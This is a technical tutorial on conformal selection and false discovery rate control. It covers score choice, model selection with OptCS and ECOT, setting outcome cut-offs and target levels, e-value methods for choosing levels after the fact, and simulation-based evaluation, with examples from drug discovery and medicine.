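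Jin and Candès compared the three options in eight simulated settings with 20 features, 1,000 training cases and 1,000 calibration cases. The settings differed in the shape of the relationship between features and outcome and in whether the noise varied with the features. Averaged over 1,000 runs, all three options kept the FDR below the 10% target. In every setting, the clipped score had the highest power, followed by calibration on bad cases and then the residual score.

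The methods can rank differently on real data. In a recruitment dataset of 215 applicants, where the outcome was whether the applicant received an offer, the residual score did almost as well as the clipped score. At target levels of 20% and 50%, both found nearly all the qualified applicants. Calibration on bad cases had much lower power because it discards every calibration case that received an offer.

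The residual score remains useful when the cut-off differs between people and nobody recorded it for the calibration cases. Jin and Candès give the example of finding patients whose cholesterol will rise above its level at their first visit, when that first measurement is missing for former patients. Without it, we cannot classify former patients as good or bad, which the clipped score requires, but the residual score requires only their later cholesterol level.

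### The best ranking

The best ranking follows from an argument based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful test at a given error rate. Let $s(x) = \mathbb{P}(Y > c \mid X = x)$ be the probability that a candidate with features $x$ is good, and let $A$ be the set of feature values that the user selects. With a large calibration set and pool, maximising power subject to the FDR limit means choosing $A$ to

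$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{X \in A\}\, s(X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{X \in A\}\,(1 - \alpha - s(X))] \le 0.$$

The first expression is the share of the pool that is both good and selected. The constraint is that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the selected candidates are bad, rearranged so that each candidate contributes separately.

A candidate with $s(x) \ge 1 - \alpha$ adds to the first expression without using any of the error allowance, so it belongs on the list. Any other candidate adds $s(x)$ expected good outcomes and uses $1 - \alpha - s(x)$ of the allowance. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a candidate with an 80% chance of being good adds 0.8 and uses 0.1, a ratio of 8, while one with a 60% chance adds 0.6 and uses 0.3, a ratio of 2. The ratio rises with $s(x)$, so the user should add candidates in decreasing order of $s(x)$ until the allowance runs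 out.

Any strictly increasing function of $s(x)$ works equally well, since only the order of the scores matters. Jin and Candès therefore recommend training the model to predict the probability of a good outcome.

### When the predicted mean ranks candidates wrongly

Many regression models predict the mean outcome instead. If the outcome is this mean plus noise with the same distribution for every candidate, candidates with higher means are also more likely to exceed $c$, so the two rankings agree. They can disagree when the noise distribution varies between candidates. Suppose the cut-off $c$ is 6 and outcomes are normally distributed. Ranked by mean, a molecule with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 comes ahead of one with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but its chance of being good is only 84%, compared with 98% for the other.

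The mean also fails as a score when a good outcome must lie within an interval. If a property has to be between 1 and 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a molecule with a mean of 2 has a 68% chance of being good, but one with a mean of 5 has a 2% chance.

When a candidate must meet several conditions, averaging the separate predictions can also rank candidates in the wrong order. A molecule with a 95% chance of being potent enough and a 30% chance of being soluble enough has an average of 62.5%, but its chance of being both is at most 30%. A molecule with a 60% chance of each has a lower average, 60%, but a 36% chance of being both if the two properties are independent.

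One remedy is to recode the outcome as 1 if it lies in the target region and 0 otherwise, and train a model to predict the recoded outcome. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* defines its targets this way and allows the score to come from a classifier, a regression model or any other predictor. cfBH with the clipped score then applies unchanged, however complicated the region is.

Another remedy keeps the full outcome. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (2025) extends cfBH to outcomes with several components and a target region $R$. Such outcomes have no natural order, so it replaces the requirement that the score never decrease in $y$ with regional monotonicity. Under this condition, no outcome outside $R$ may score higher than an outcome inside it for the same features. The procedure scores each candidate with a point from $R$ in place of the unknown outcome. If the candidate is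 bad, this cannot lower its score or, therefore, its p-value, as in the proof for cfBH. The FDR is then at most $\alpha$ for any sample size, under a similar exchangeability condition. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) uses regional monotonicity for targets that combine several conditions.

By the Neyman-Pearson argument, no score can have more power than the true membership probability in large samples. A model of the full outcome can still help estimate that probability from limited data, because a 0-or-1 label omits how far each outcome was from the region's boundary.

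*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases a selection rule directly on the Neyman-Pearson argument. The method models the whole distribution of the outcome given the features and ranks candidates by the ratio of the probability of a bad outcome to that of a good one. Without using p-values, it finds the loosest cut-off at which at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the selected calibration cases are bad, then applies that cut-off to the candidates.

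In one simulation, the outcomes came from a mixture of two groups, and the relationship between the outcome and a single feature differed between the groups. With 1,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases and a target level of 10%, the new rule had a power of about 70–74% using a mixture model, while cfBH with the clipped score had about 40–43% using an ordinary regression model that did not fit the data. With the same regression model, the new rule performed about as well as cfBH.

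Most of the gain thus came from the better model. cfBH could also have ranked candidates by the mixture model's probabilities, but the simulation did not include that combination. Qin and colleagues attribute the low power of conformal selection to replacing the unknown outcome with $c$, which makes p-values too large. This is true of the residual score, but under the clipped score a bad candidate gets the same score from $c$ as from its true outcome, so the replacement does not inflate p-values.

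The proof of FDR control holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. The mixture model's realised error was slightly higher than cfBH's, and adding 0.5 or 1 to the count of bad calibration cases lowered that error slightly.

### Why the longest shortlist is a trap

Running cfBH with several models and keeping the longest shortlist breaks the FDR guarantee. Suppose a pool contains no good candidates and 20 models rank it at random, independently of each other. Any non-empty shortlist is then entirely wrong, so the FDR is the probability of getting one. If that probability is 10% for each model, the chance that at least one of the 20 returns a non-empty list is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, and this is the FDR when the user keeps the longest list.

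The damage is smaller with useful models, but it has the same cause. The longest list tends to come from a model that happened to give low scores to the bad calibration cases, which makes the candidates look better than they are. The warning also applies to choosing a procedure. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* points out that its guarantees do not hold if a user picks a calibration rule after comparing the selections of several.

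Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, give a method, OptCS, that can choose among models with the calibration data and still control the FDR. It makes a separate choice for each candidate $j$:

1. Add candidate $j$ to the calibration set as if it were a bad case.
2. For each model, compute the p-values of all the other candidates against this enlarged set, and set the p-value of candidate $j$ to zero.
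3. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule for each model. Choose the model with the longest list and call the length of that list $\hat R_j$.
4. Use the chosen model to compute the ordinary conformal p-value $p_j$ against the original calibration set.
5. Keep candidate $j$ provisionally if $p_j \le \alpha \hat R_j/m$.
6. After doing this for every candidate, remove those whose $\hat R_j$ is too large compared with the length of the final list.

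The first three steps treat candidate $j$ like a calibration case. If the candidate is bad, swapping it with any calibration case would not change the chosen model or $\hat R_j$. Given the enlarged set, the candidate is therefore still equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so the probability that it is bad and passes the fifth step is at most $\alpha \hat R_j/m$. Each candidate then contributes at most $\alpha/m$ to the FDR, as in the proof for cfBH.

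The last step is needed because $\hat R_j$ differs between candidates. A candidate may have passed with a limit suited to a list of 60 when the final list has only 20. In the strictest version, $\hat R_j$ must not exceed the final length. Bai and Jin recommend multiplying every $\hat R_j$ by the same random number between 0 and 1 before the comparison, which keeps the guarantee and removes fewer candidates.

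OptCS was tested in eight simulated settings with 11 or 24 models. Keeping the longest list pushed the FDR far above the limit. With the recommended random number, OptCS had higher power than every valid alternative tested, such as picking a model at random or setting aside half the calibration data to choose one. The results were similar on five drug-discovery datasets of 902 to 17,180 candidates, with up to 17 deep-learning models each.

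### Using all labelled data for training and calibration

Splitting the labelled data weakens both the model and the calibration. Bai and Jin avoid the split with a second version, OptCS-Full. It adds all the candidates to the training data with the label "bad", then scores each calibration case and each candidate with a model trained on everything except that case. Bad candidates and bad calibration cases are treated the same way, so they remain comparable, and the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg rule controls the FDR.

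With ideal training, labelling good candidates as bad only multiplies every predicted probability by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But in practice it makes good cases rarer in the training data, so Bai and Jin compensate by repeating them.

The table lists the computation required, measured as the number of models to train, for $K$ models, $n$ calibration cases and $m$ candidates. The last column gives an example with 6 models, 400 calibration cases and 1,000 candidates.

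| Method | Chooses a model | Trains on all labelled data | Models to train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfBH | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| OptCS-MSel (the six steps above) | yes | no | K, or none if pre-trained | 6 |
| OptCS-Full | no | yes | n + m | 1,400 |
| OptCS-Full, one shared model | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| OptCS-Full-MSel | yes | yes | K(n + m) | 8,400 |
| OptCS-Full-MSel, shared models | yes | yes | K | 6 |

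The shared-model versions train on every case at once. They still control the FDR, but they may lose power because each case influences the model that scores it. With small models, the full versions run fast enough to be practical. With 200 calibration cases and 500 candidates, OptCS-Full took 30 to 40 seconds with support vector machines and a few minutes with random forests.

*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (Huo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more general principle, which is to test a candidate by reordering it with the calibration cases in every possible way, rebuilding the score each time, and checking how extreme the original result is. This allows any reuse of the data, but it would take about $m \times (n+1)!$ rounds of training. The paper's practical methods build scores that do not change under such reordering, so they need no retraining.

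The simplest of these methods, ECOT-bi, trains one classifier to separate the known good cases from a mixture of the known bad cases and all the candidates. The classifier gets no information about which members of the mixture are candidates, so bad candidates and bad calibration cases remain exchangeable. Each candidate's p-value is its rank among all the known bad cases, and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule uses these p-values to select candidates.

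Huo and colleagues tested ECOT-bi on five outlier-detection datasets, treating outliers as the good cases. They used 400 known bad cases, 100 known good cases and 1,000 candidates, of which 5% were good. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, ECOT-bi found 73% of the good candidates in a credit-card dataset, compared with 21% for a method that splits the data and calibrates on bad cases only. On the satellite dataset, the figures were 86% and 57%.

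They also compared a version that chooses among six models against the two model-choosing versions of OptCS, this time with 380 bad and 20 good labelled cases. The table gives the power and running time in seconds for four of the datasets. On the fifth, a mammography dataset, every method had low power. The realised FDR was below 10% throughout.

| Dataset | ECOT | OptCS-MSel | OptCS-Full-MSel |
|---|---|---|---|
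| Credit card | 76.9% (30 s) | 20.7% (19 s) | 43.7% (2,465 s) |
| Satellite | 88.9% (26 s) | 44.3% (12 s) | 74.1% (1,346 s) |
| Shuttle | 81.5% (24 s) | 29.7% (14 s) | 45.2% (670 s) |
| Forest cover | 86.7% (24 s) | 50.6% (14 s) | 59.0% (686 s) |

These conditions suit ECOT. With only 20 good labelled cases, any method that splits them has few to learn from. Because 95% of the candidates are bad, calibrating on bad cases leaves little of the allowed error rate unused, and the mixture contains few good cases. If half the candidates were good, more of the allowed error rate would go unused and the mixture would contain more good cases. Huo and colleagues propose removing likely good candidates from the mixture before training, and they did so in this comparison.

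ECOT and the full-data versions of OptCS also need the candidates at training time, so a laboratory must retrain for each new batch. With cfBH, it can keep the same model for every batch.

### Dividing the labelled data

No single split is best. Bai and Jin tried training on 25%, 50% and 75% of 500 labelled cases, and the most powerful split varied between settings. A user can instead start from the shortlist. Under the cut-off condition for the clipped score, the number of bad calibration cases that score at least as high as the last member of a list of $k$ candidates can be at most

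$$\frac{\alpha k (n+1)}{m} - 1.$$

Suppose there are 500 candidates, the target level is 10% and the user hopes for a list of 50. With 99 calibration cases, a single bad case that scores as high as the 50th candidate rules out a list of that length. With 499 calibration cases, up to four such cases are allowed. If 5% of the model's top 50 candidates are bad on average, a list of 50 qualifies about 61% of the time with 99 calibration cases and about 89% of the time with 499. It is therefore worth having a calibration set several times the minimum needed for the desired list, but labelled cases beyond that are probably more useful for training.

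Every decision that uses outcomes, including the choice of features, model settings and score function, should be made using only the training set. A user with enough data can set aside part of that set to compare models, ideally by how many good cases each one ranks near the top, and then run cfBH once with the best model. It is a mistake to run cfBH with several models, or on several random splits, and keep the longest shortlist.

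With only a few hundred labelled cases and a model that trains in seconds, OptCS-Full or ECOT can make better use of the data. If the models are already trained and retraining them would take a lot of compute, OptCS-MSel can choose among them without a separate selection set. Choosing among nearly equal options can reduce power, though. In Bai and Jin's test on automatically generated radiology reports, OptCS-Full with a single good type of model had slightly higher power than the version that also chose among several types.

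## How the outcome cut-off and the target level shape the result

Conformal selection involves three thresholds that are easy to confuse. The user sets the outcome cut-off $c$, in the units of the outcome itself, and the target level $\alpha$. The procedure then works out the score cut-off from the data. (A limit on the model's uncertainty, used as a filter, would be a fourth.)

The target level and the score cut-off are the easiest to mix up, because both often lie between 0 and 1. In the HIV experiment by Jin and Candès, a target level of 10% led to a score cut-off of about 0.8, while a target level of 50% usually led to one between 0.2 and 0.4. These cut-offs apply only to the neural network used in that experiment. The table shows averages over 100 random splits, with the clipped score and about 8,200 candidates.

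| Target level | Realised FDR | Power | Shortlist length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

### Moving the outcome cut-off changes the question

Suppose the binding strengths in a library follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The null share is 50% at $c = 5$, 84% at $c = 6$ and 98% at $c = 7$. A molecule with a strength of 6.5 is a correct pick at $c = 6$ but a false discovery at $c = 7$, so two laboratories that both report an FDR of 10% may be making very different claims if they use different cut-offs. Their power is not comparable either, because power is the share found of the top 16% of the library at $c = 6$ and of the top 2% at $c = 7$.

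If a list is selected for $c = 7$ with an FDR of at most 10%, its FDR is also at most 10% at $c = 6$, because every molecule that is bad at $c = 6$ is also bad at $c = 7$. A list selected for $c = 6$ has no such guarantee at $c = 7$.

Jin and Candès varied the outcome cut-off in a dataset of 30,060 drug-target pairs with measured binding strengths. For each pair, they set the cut-off $c$ to the 70th, 80th or 90th percentile of the training outcomes for the same target, so roughly 70%, 80% or 90% of pairs were bad. The FDR stayed at or below the target level at all three cut-offs, but power fell as the cut-off rose.

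### How FDR and power respond to the target level

With the clipped score and large samples, the effect of $\alpha$ follows from a short calculation. Let $\pi_0$ be the null share, and let $G_0(t)$ and $G_1(t)$ be the shares of bad and good candidates with a score of at least $t$. As the calibration set and the pool grow, the estimated FDP of the list with score cut-off $t$ approaches its true value,

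$$Q(t) = \frac{\pi_0 G_0(t)}{\pi_0 G_0(t) + (1-\pi_0)\,G_1(t)}.$$

cfBH takes the lowest $t$ at which $Q(t) \le \alpha$. At the bottom of the score range, every candidate is on the list, so $G_0(t) = G_1(t) = 1$ and $Q(t) = \pi_0$. If $\alpha$ is at least $\pi_0$, this list already qualifies. The procedure selects the whole pool, the FDR is $\pi_0$ and the power is 1.

If $\alpha$ is below $\pi_0$, the procedure has to raise the cut-off until $Q(t)$ falls to $\alpha$. If $Q$ varies continuously and does fall that far, the result is a cut-off $t^*$ with $Q(t^*) = \alpha$. Both cases together give

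$$\text{FDR} = \min(\alpha, \pi_0), \qquad \text{Power} = G_1(t^*),$$

where $t^*$ is the bottom of the score range if $\alpha \ge \pi_0$. A plot of realised FDR against $\alpha$ thus rises along the diagonal and becomes flat at the null share.

The model does not appear in the formula for the FDR, so the flat part of the curve cannot be used to judge the model's quality. The rising part is little more informative. Suppose the scores are random numbers and the calibration set is very large. Each p-value is then uniform between 0 and $\pi_0$, and for $\alpha$ below $\pi_0$ the Benjamini-Hochberg rule returns a non-empty list with probability $\alpha/\pi_0$. On average, a share $\pi_0$ of such a list is bad, so the FDR is $(\alpha/\pi_0) \times \pi_0 = \alpha$. With a null share of 70% and a target level of 35%, half of all runs return nothing and the other half return lists that are 70% bad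 on average. The realised FDR is then exactly on target, and only the power shows that the model is useless.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that bad candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and good candidates' scores one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Setting $Q(t) = \alpha$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1-\Phi(t)}{1-\Phi(t-2)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0},$$

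where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving for $t$ gives the score cut-off, and the power is $1-\Phi(t-2)$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$. Its last column gives the probability that a candidate exactly at the score cut-off is bad.

| Null share | Score cut-off | Power | Chance that the last pick is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.51 | 7% | 18% |
| 90% | 2.79 | 22% | 20% |
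| 50% | 1.40 | 73% | 31% |
| 10% | none | 100% | close to 100% |

The model separates good from bad equally well in all four rows, yet its power ranges from 7% to 100%. Two models therefore cannot be ranked by their power if it was measured on pools with different null shares. The first row also resembles the HIV data. With a null share of 97%, the two bell curves give a power of 7%, 15% and 40% at target levels of 10%, 20% and 50%, compared with 8%, 17% and 41% in the experiment.

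The next table keeps the null share at 70% and compares this model with a much weaker one, whose good candidates have a mean score of only 0.5.

| Target level | Realised FDR, both models | Power, good mean 2 | Power, good mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 51% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 84% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 96% | 17% |
| 65% | 65% | 99.8% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

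At a target level of 65%, the weak model has 81% power, but it shortlists 69% of the pool. A random shortlist of that size would have found 69% of the good candidates. A candidate at the score cut-off has a 76% chance of being bad, which is worse than a random draw from the pool.

In a real dataset, changing $c$ changes the two score distributions as well as the null share. A higher cut-off reclassifies moderately strong molecules as bad, and these tend to have fairly high scores. The user therefore has to repeat the calculation for each cut-off, because changing only $\pi_0$ is not enough.

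### Setting both thresholds in advance

The outcome cut-off should come from what the next stage needs, such as the weakest binding that would justify a follow-up experiment. Jin and Candès suggest deciding when a health risk counts as high from domain knowledge or the experience of former patients, but not from the calibration data.

For the target level, costs are a natural starting point. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, let $\omega$ be the cost of a false discovery divided by the benefit of a true one. A pick that is bad with probability $e$ has an expected value proportional to $(1-e) - \omega e$, which is positive only if

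$$e < \frac{1}{1+\omega}.$$

If the loss from a false lead is four times the gain from a true discovery, a candidate is worth pursuing only if its probability of being false is below 20%. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) derive the same limit in *A frequentist local false discovery rate* without assuming that the truth of each hypothesis is random.

This limit applies to each pick, while $\alpha$ applies to the average error across the list. Setting $\alpha$ to the break-even value would be a mistake, because a list with that average error is worth no more than an empty one. The gains from the confident picks at the top would only offset the losses from the poor ones at the bottom. Soloff and colleagues reran simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and found settings where the FDR was at most 5% but the last discovery was false more than 30% of the time.

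The target level must therefore be below $1/(1+\omega)$, but how far below depends on the pool and the model. In the example with good scores centred on 2 and a break-even value of 20%, the most valuable list has an FDR of about 10% when the null share is 90%, and about 7% when it is 50%.

Soloff and colleagues also give a procedure that directly controls the chance of error in the last pick. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule takes the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} - \alpha k/m$ is at most zero. Their rule takes the $k$ that minimizes $p_{(k)} - \ell k/m$, where the user chooses $\ell$. The probability that the last pick is false is then $\pi_0\ell$. The proof assumes independent p-values, so it does not cover conformal ones.

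The target level $\alpha$ is useful only below the null share, since any level at or above that share selects the whole pool. The model also sets a lower limit, because most runs return little or nothing if almost no candidate has an error probability below $\alpha$.

Jin and Candès suggest a level moderately above the proportion of good outcomes in the training data, but this works poorly when good outcomes are rare or common. In the HIV data, the level would be perhaps 5%, where power is even lower than the 8% they found at a level of 10%. If 60% of outcomes are good, the level would be above 60%, and the procedure would select everyone because only 40% of candidates are null.

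A rehearsal is more informative. The user can set aside some labelled cases that belong neither to the final calibration set nor to the model's training data, divide them into a mock calibration set and a mock pool, and run cfBH at several levels. This shows how long the lists are and how many good cases they contain. The expected length is roughly

$$\frac{m\,(1-\pi_0) \times \text{power}}{1-\alpha}.$$

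For 1,000 candidates with a null share of 90%, a target level of 10% and a power of 22%, this gives about 24 selected candidates. If the laboratory needs 50, it can raise $\alpha$ at this point without affecting the guarantee, because it has not used the real calibration set or the real candidates to make the decision.

### Choosing the target level after seeing the results

Many users nevertheless raise $\alpha$ when the shortlist turns out too short, which voids the FDR guarantee.

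Gao (2026), in *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, gives a simple counterexample. Suppose all candidates are bad, their p-values are independent and uniform, and the user reports the smallest level at which the Benjamini-Hochberg rule selects anything. The rule selects something at level $\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, so the reported level is uniform between 0 and 1. In one run out of twenty, the user reports an FDR of 5% or less, even though every selected candidate is bad in every run.

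A level that depends on the data needs a different kind of guarantee. If $\hat\alpha$ is the level the user reports, one option is to require

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

For a fixed level, this is the same as ordinary FDR control. When the level varies, it penalises errors more heavily if the user reports a low level. An FDP of 20% counts as 4 in the average if the reported level was 5%, but as 0.4 if it was 50%. Fischer and Sechidis (2025) show in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* that this average is infinite in Gao's counterexample, because it equals the integral of $1/x$ from 0 to 1.

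### How e-values allow a later choice

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ under the null hypothesis, so an e-value of 20 is at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.05.

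The e-BH procedure is the counterpart of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and selects the first $k$ candidates, where $k$ is the largest number with $E_{(k)} \ge m/(\alpha k)$. Each selected candidate then has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha|R|)$, so a false discovery contributes at most $\alpha E_j/m$ to the FDP. Adding up these contributions gives

$$\frac{\text{FDP}}{\alpha} \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \text{ bad}} E_j.$$

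The right-hand side does not contain $\alpha$ and its expected value is at most 1, so the ratio guarantee holds for all levels at once, including one chosen after looking at the results. The same argument fails for uniform p-values because it needs the average of $1/p$ to be finite, and that average is infinite.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, apply this to conformal selection. Their method, post-hoc conformal selection, has four steps.

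1. Give every calibration case a non-negative score $S_i = S(X_i, Y_i)$ that never increases with the outcome, and every candidate the score $\hat S_j = S(X_j, c)$. Their experiments use $(\hat\mu/(1-\hat\mu))^\gamma$ for a bad outcome, where $\hat\mu$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, and a tiny constant for a good one.
2. Compute the conformal e-value of each candidate, which is its score divided by the average score of the calibration cases and the candidate together:
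$$E_j = \frac{(n+1)\,\hat S_j}{\sum_{i=1}^n S_i + \hat S_j}.$$
3. For each $k$, pair the list of the $k$ largest e-values with the level $\hat\alpha_k = \min\{1, m/(k E_{(k)})\}$.
4. Choose any list and report its level. The choice can maximise a formula, such as the expected number of correct picks, $k(1-\hat\alpha_k)$, or give the lowest level among lists with at least a required length.

The proof resembles the one for cfBH. A candidate's e-value averages exactly 1 when it is computed with the true outcome in place of $c$. For a bad candidate, using $c$ instead can only lower the e-value.

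The table uses the earlier ten-candidate example to show the drawback. It compares the Benjamini-Hochberg estimate for each list with the level that post-hoc conformal selection would report for two values of $\gamma$, with the scores of good calibration cases set to zero.

| List length | Benjamini-Hochberg estimate | Post-hoc level, γ = 1 | Post-hoc level, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 77% | 51% |
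| 2 | 25.0% | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 33% | 18% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 40% | 36% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 65% | 100% |
| 7 | 21.4% | 74% | 100% |

A user who fixed $\alpha$ at 12.5% in advance would have obtained the list of four at that level. A user who chooses the same list afterwards has to report 18% or 33%. The larger $\gamma$ improves the results for short lists but makes them much worse for long ones, because the single bad calibration case at 0.82 then dominates the average. Since $\gamma$ is part of the score, the user must fix it without looking at the calibration outcomes. The user can choose only the list and its level afterwards.

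Zhu and Simeone state that the outcome cut-off $c$ may also depend on the data. That is correct for a score that does not involve $c$, such as $\exp(\hat\mu(x) - y)$. But the score in their experiments involves $c$, so changing the cut-off changes every calibration score and the proof no longer applies.

In tests on a recruitment dataset and on sensor readings from the space shuttle, each list had to contain at least 10% of the pool. The method met this requirement in every run, and its average ratio of FDP to reported level stayed below one. A naive version, which reported the Benjamini-Hochberg estimate for the chosen list, had an average ratio above one. Bounds on the FDP that hold for all lists at once kept the ratio below one but were loose.

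Another comparison method used half of the calibration data to choose the level and the other half to run cfBH. It was also conservative, and it often missed the size requirement on the shuttle data. Zhu and Simeone describe its guarantee as intact, but the method chooses the level using the same candidates it then selects from. If both halves are very large, they produce nearly identical p-values and the method becomes the naive one. A rehearsal on labelled cases avoids this problem because it doesn't use the real candidates.

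Zhu and Simeone also ran ordinary cfBH at a fixed level equal to the average level their method had reported. cfBH had lower power than their method and returned lists shorter than required in a noticeable share of runs. Their method's post-hoc lists sometimes had a higher FDP, most clearly on a dataset of musk molecules.

### What the ratio guarantee leaves open

Zhu and Simeone derive from the ratio guarantee that the average FDP is approximately at most the average reported level when that level varies little. Vovk (2026), in *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure*, shows that this bound can fail badly otherwise. Vovk's example has two hypotheses, of which only the first is truly null. Its e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, while the other e-value is always 100. The researcher reports the largest list whose level is at most 25%.

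When the first e-value is 2, the researcher selects both hypotheses at the 25% level, and the FDP is 50%. When it is 0, the researcher selects only the second hypothesis at the 2% level, and the FDP is zero. The ratio of the FDP to the reported level averages exactly 1, as the guarantee allows, but the average FDP is 25% and the average reported level is 13.5%.

Vovk's levels come from the closed e-BH procedure, which considers every possible set of true null hypotheses and is never worse than ordinary e-BH. For e-values of 10, 10 and 1, ordinary e-BH assigns levels of 30%, 15% and 100% to lists of one, two and three hypotheses, while the closed version assigns 18%, 14% and 33%. Vovk's algorithm computes all these levels in time proportional to the square of the number of hypotheses. The improvement does not automatically apply to conformal selection, where the e-values are valid only on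 average over whether each candidate turns out to be bad.

*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) extends the later choice of level to a broad class of procedures based on e-values. However, some formulas for converting p-values into e-values contain a level of their own, which the user has to fix in advance.

In some problems, choosing the level later does not reduce the number of discoveries. Fischer and Sechidis study knockoffs, a method that selects relevant variables by comparing each one with an artificial copy. At a target level of 20%, the standard method must select at least five variables or none. In 2,000 simulated datasets with three relevant variables, it selected none 1,490 times. In those runs, the post-hoc version selected 3.27 variables on average and reported an average level of 31.3%. In the other 510, the post-hoc version selected the same variables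 as the standard method but reported a lower level, 17.8% on average. The standard knockoff method is already a form of e-BH, so it loses no power by switching to e-values. cfBH uses p-values, so switching reduces its power.

### Aiming for a number of discoveries

Gao's method is for users who know how many candidates they can follow up. The example uses a breast-cancer dataset with the activity of 3,170 genes in 15 tumours. The investigator wants about 50 genes and would accept an FDR of up to 50%. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule selects no genes at a level of 5% and nearly 200 at 50%. The lowest level that yields at least 50 genes is about 22%, but reporting that level would repeat the mistake in the counterexample.

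Discovery-targeted control avoids this by hiding part of the information while it chooses the level. For a target of $K$ discoveries among $m$ hypotheses, it works as follows.

1. Generate $B$ artificial p-values, uniform between 0 and 1, and mix them with the real ones without labels. Gao recommends $B = m$.
2. Find the smallest $\hat t$ at which the number of values up to $\hat t$ in the mixture, minus the $B\hat t$ artificial ones expected there, reaches $K$.
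3. Set the level to
$$\hat\alpha = \frac{m}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + B\hat t}{B+1},$$
or to the nearest acceptable value if this is outside the range the user fixed in advance.
4. Reveal the labels, compute a conformal p-value for each hypothesis by ranking it among the artificial values, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at level $\hat\alpha$.

While the labels are hidden, a real p-value whose null hypothesis is true looks just like an artificial one. Its rank among the artificial values is therefore still equally likely to be any position after the level is chosen. This gives a stronger result than the ratio guarantee. Among all runs that report a level of 24%, for example, the average FDP is at most 24%, so the user can interpret the reported level as if it had been fixed in advance.

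Gao compared the method with e-BH and with bounds on the FDP, converted to satisfy the ratio guarantee. A second dataset contained 1,040 mouse proteins. The target was 60 and the maximum level was 30%. The table gives the number of discoveries and the reported level.

| Method | Guarantee | Breast cancer, target 50 | Mouse proteins, target 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Benjamini-Hochberg level that reaches the target | none | 51 at 22% | 63 at 22% |
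| Discovery-targeted control | FDR, given the reported level | 64 at 24% | 59 at 20% |
| e-BH, score fixed in advance | ratio | 0 at 50% | 13 at 30% |
| e-BH, score learned from the data | ratio | 0 at 50% | 0 at 30% |
| FDP bound by Song and colleagues | ratio | 0 at 50% | 0 at 30% |

An older FDP bound by Katsevich and Ramdas allowed 28 discoveries in the breast-cancer data, also at 50%. e-BH does much worse here than in Zhu and Simeone's experiments, partly because Gao capped the reported level. Zhu and Simeone require a long enough list but set no such cap, so the reported level can be high.

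Discovery-targeted control gives up a little efficiency for its flexibility. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, 200 real effects and a target of 100 discoveries, it made 102.9 discoveries on average at a mean level of 16.7%. Choosing the level from a second, independent dataset of the same size gave 100.4 discoveries at 15.6%. The target is approximate, as in the example with 64 genes, and the list can fall well short of it if the maximum level is too low for the strength of the signal.

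For model scores, Gao's extension replaces the artificial p-values with known bad cases, using some to estimate how bad cases score and the rest for calibration. In the protein data, the bad cases were 421 reference proteins, with 121 used for the estimate and 300 for calibration. This version ranks candidates against bad cases only, so it is conservative when many candidates are good. Using bad cases to choose the level also leaves fewer for calibration, which makes the p-values coarser. A laboratory with few known inactive molecules may therefore do better to test the procedure on old data and fix $\alpha$ before the screen.

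## Measuring realised FDR and power across target levels

To test a selection procedure on old data, a user takes cases with known outcomes and treats some of them as candidates. One run gives one shortlist and one FDP. The FDR is an average over repetitions, so the user has to repeat the whole procedure many times:

1. Split the labelled cases at random into a training set, a calibration set and a mock pool. Keep the ratio of calibration cases to candidates close to the one planned for real use, because it determines the shortest possible list.
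2. Train the model, compute the p-values and make a selection at each target level on a grid, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and so on.
3. Reveal the outcomes in the mock pool. For each level, record the FDP, the share of good cases found and the length of the list.
4. Repeat with a new random split, typically 100 times or more, and average each quantity over the runs.
5. Plot the mean FDP and the mean power against $\alpha$. Add the diagonal, where realised FDR equals $\alpha$, and a horizontal line at the null share, where the FDR curve should flatten.

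The FDR curve should lie on or below the diagonal, apart from noise. All its points come from the same splits, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. Nine points slightly above the diagonal are therefore much weaker evidence of a problem than nine such points from separate experiments would be.

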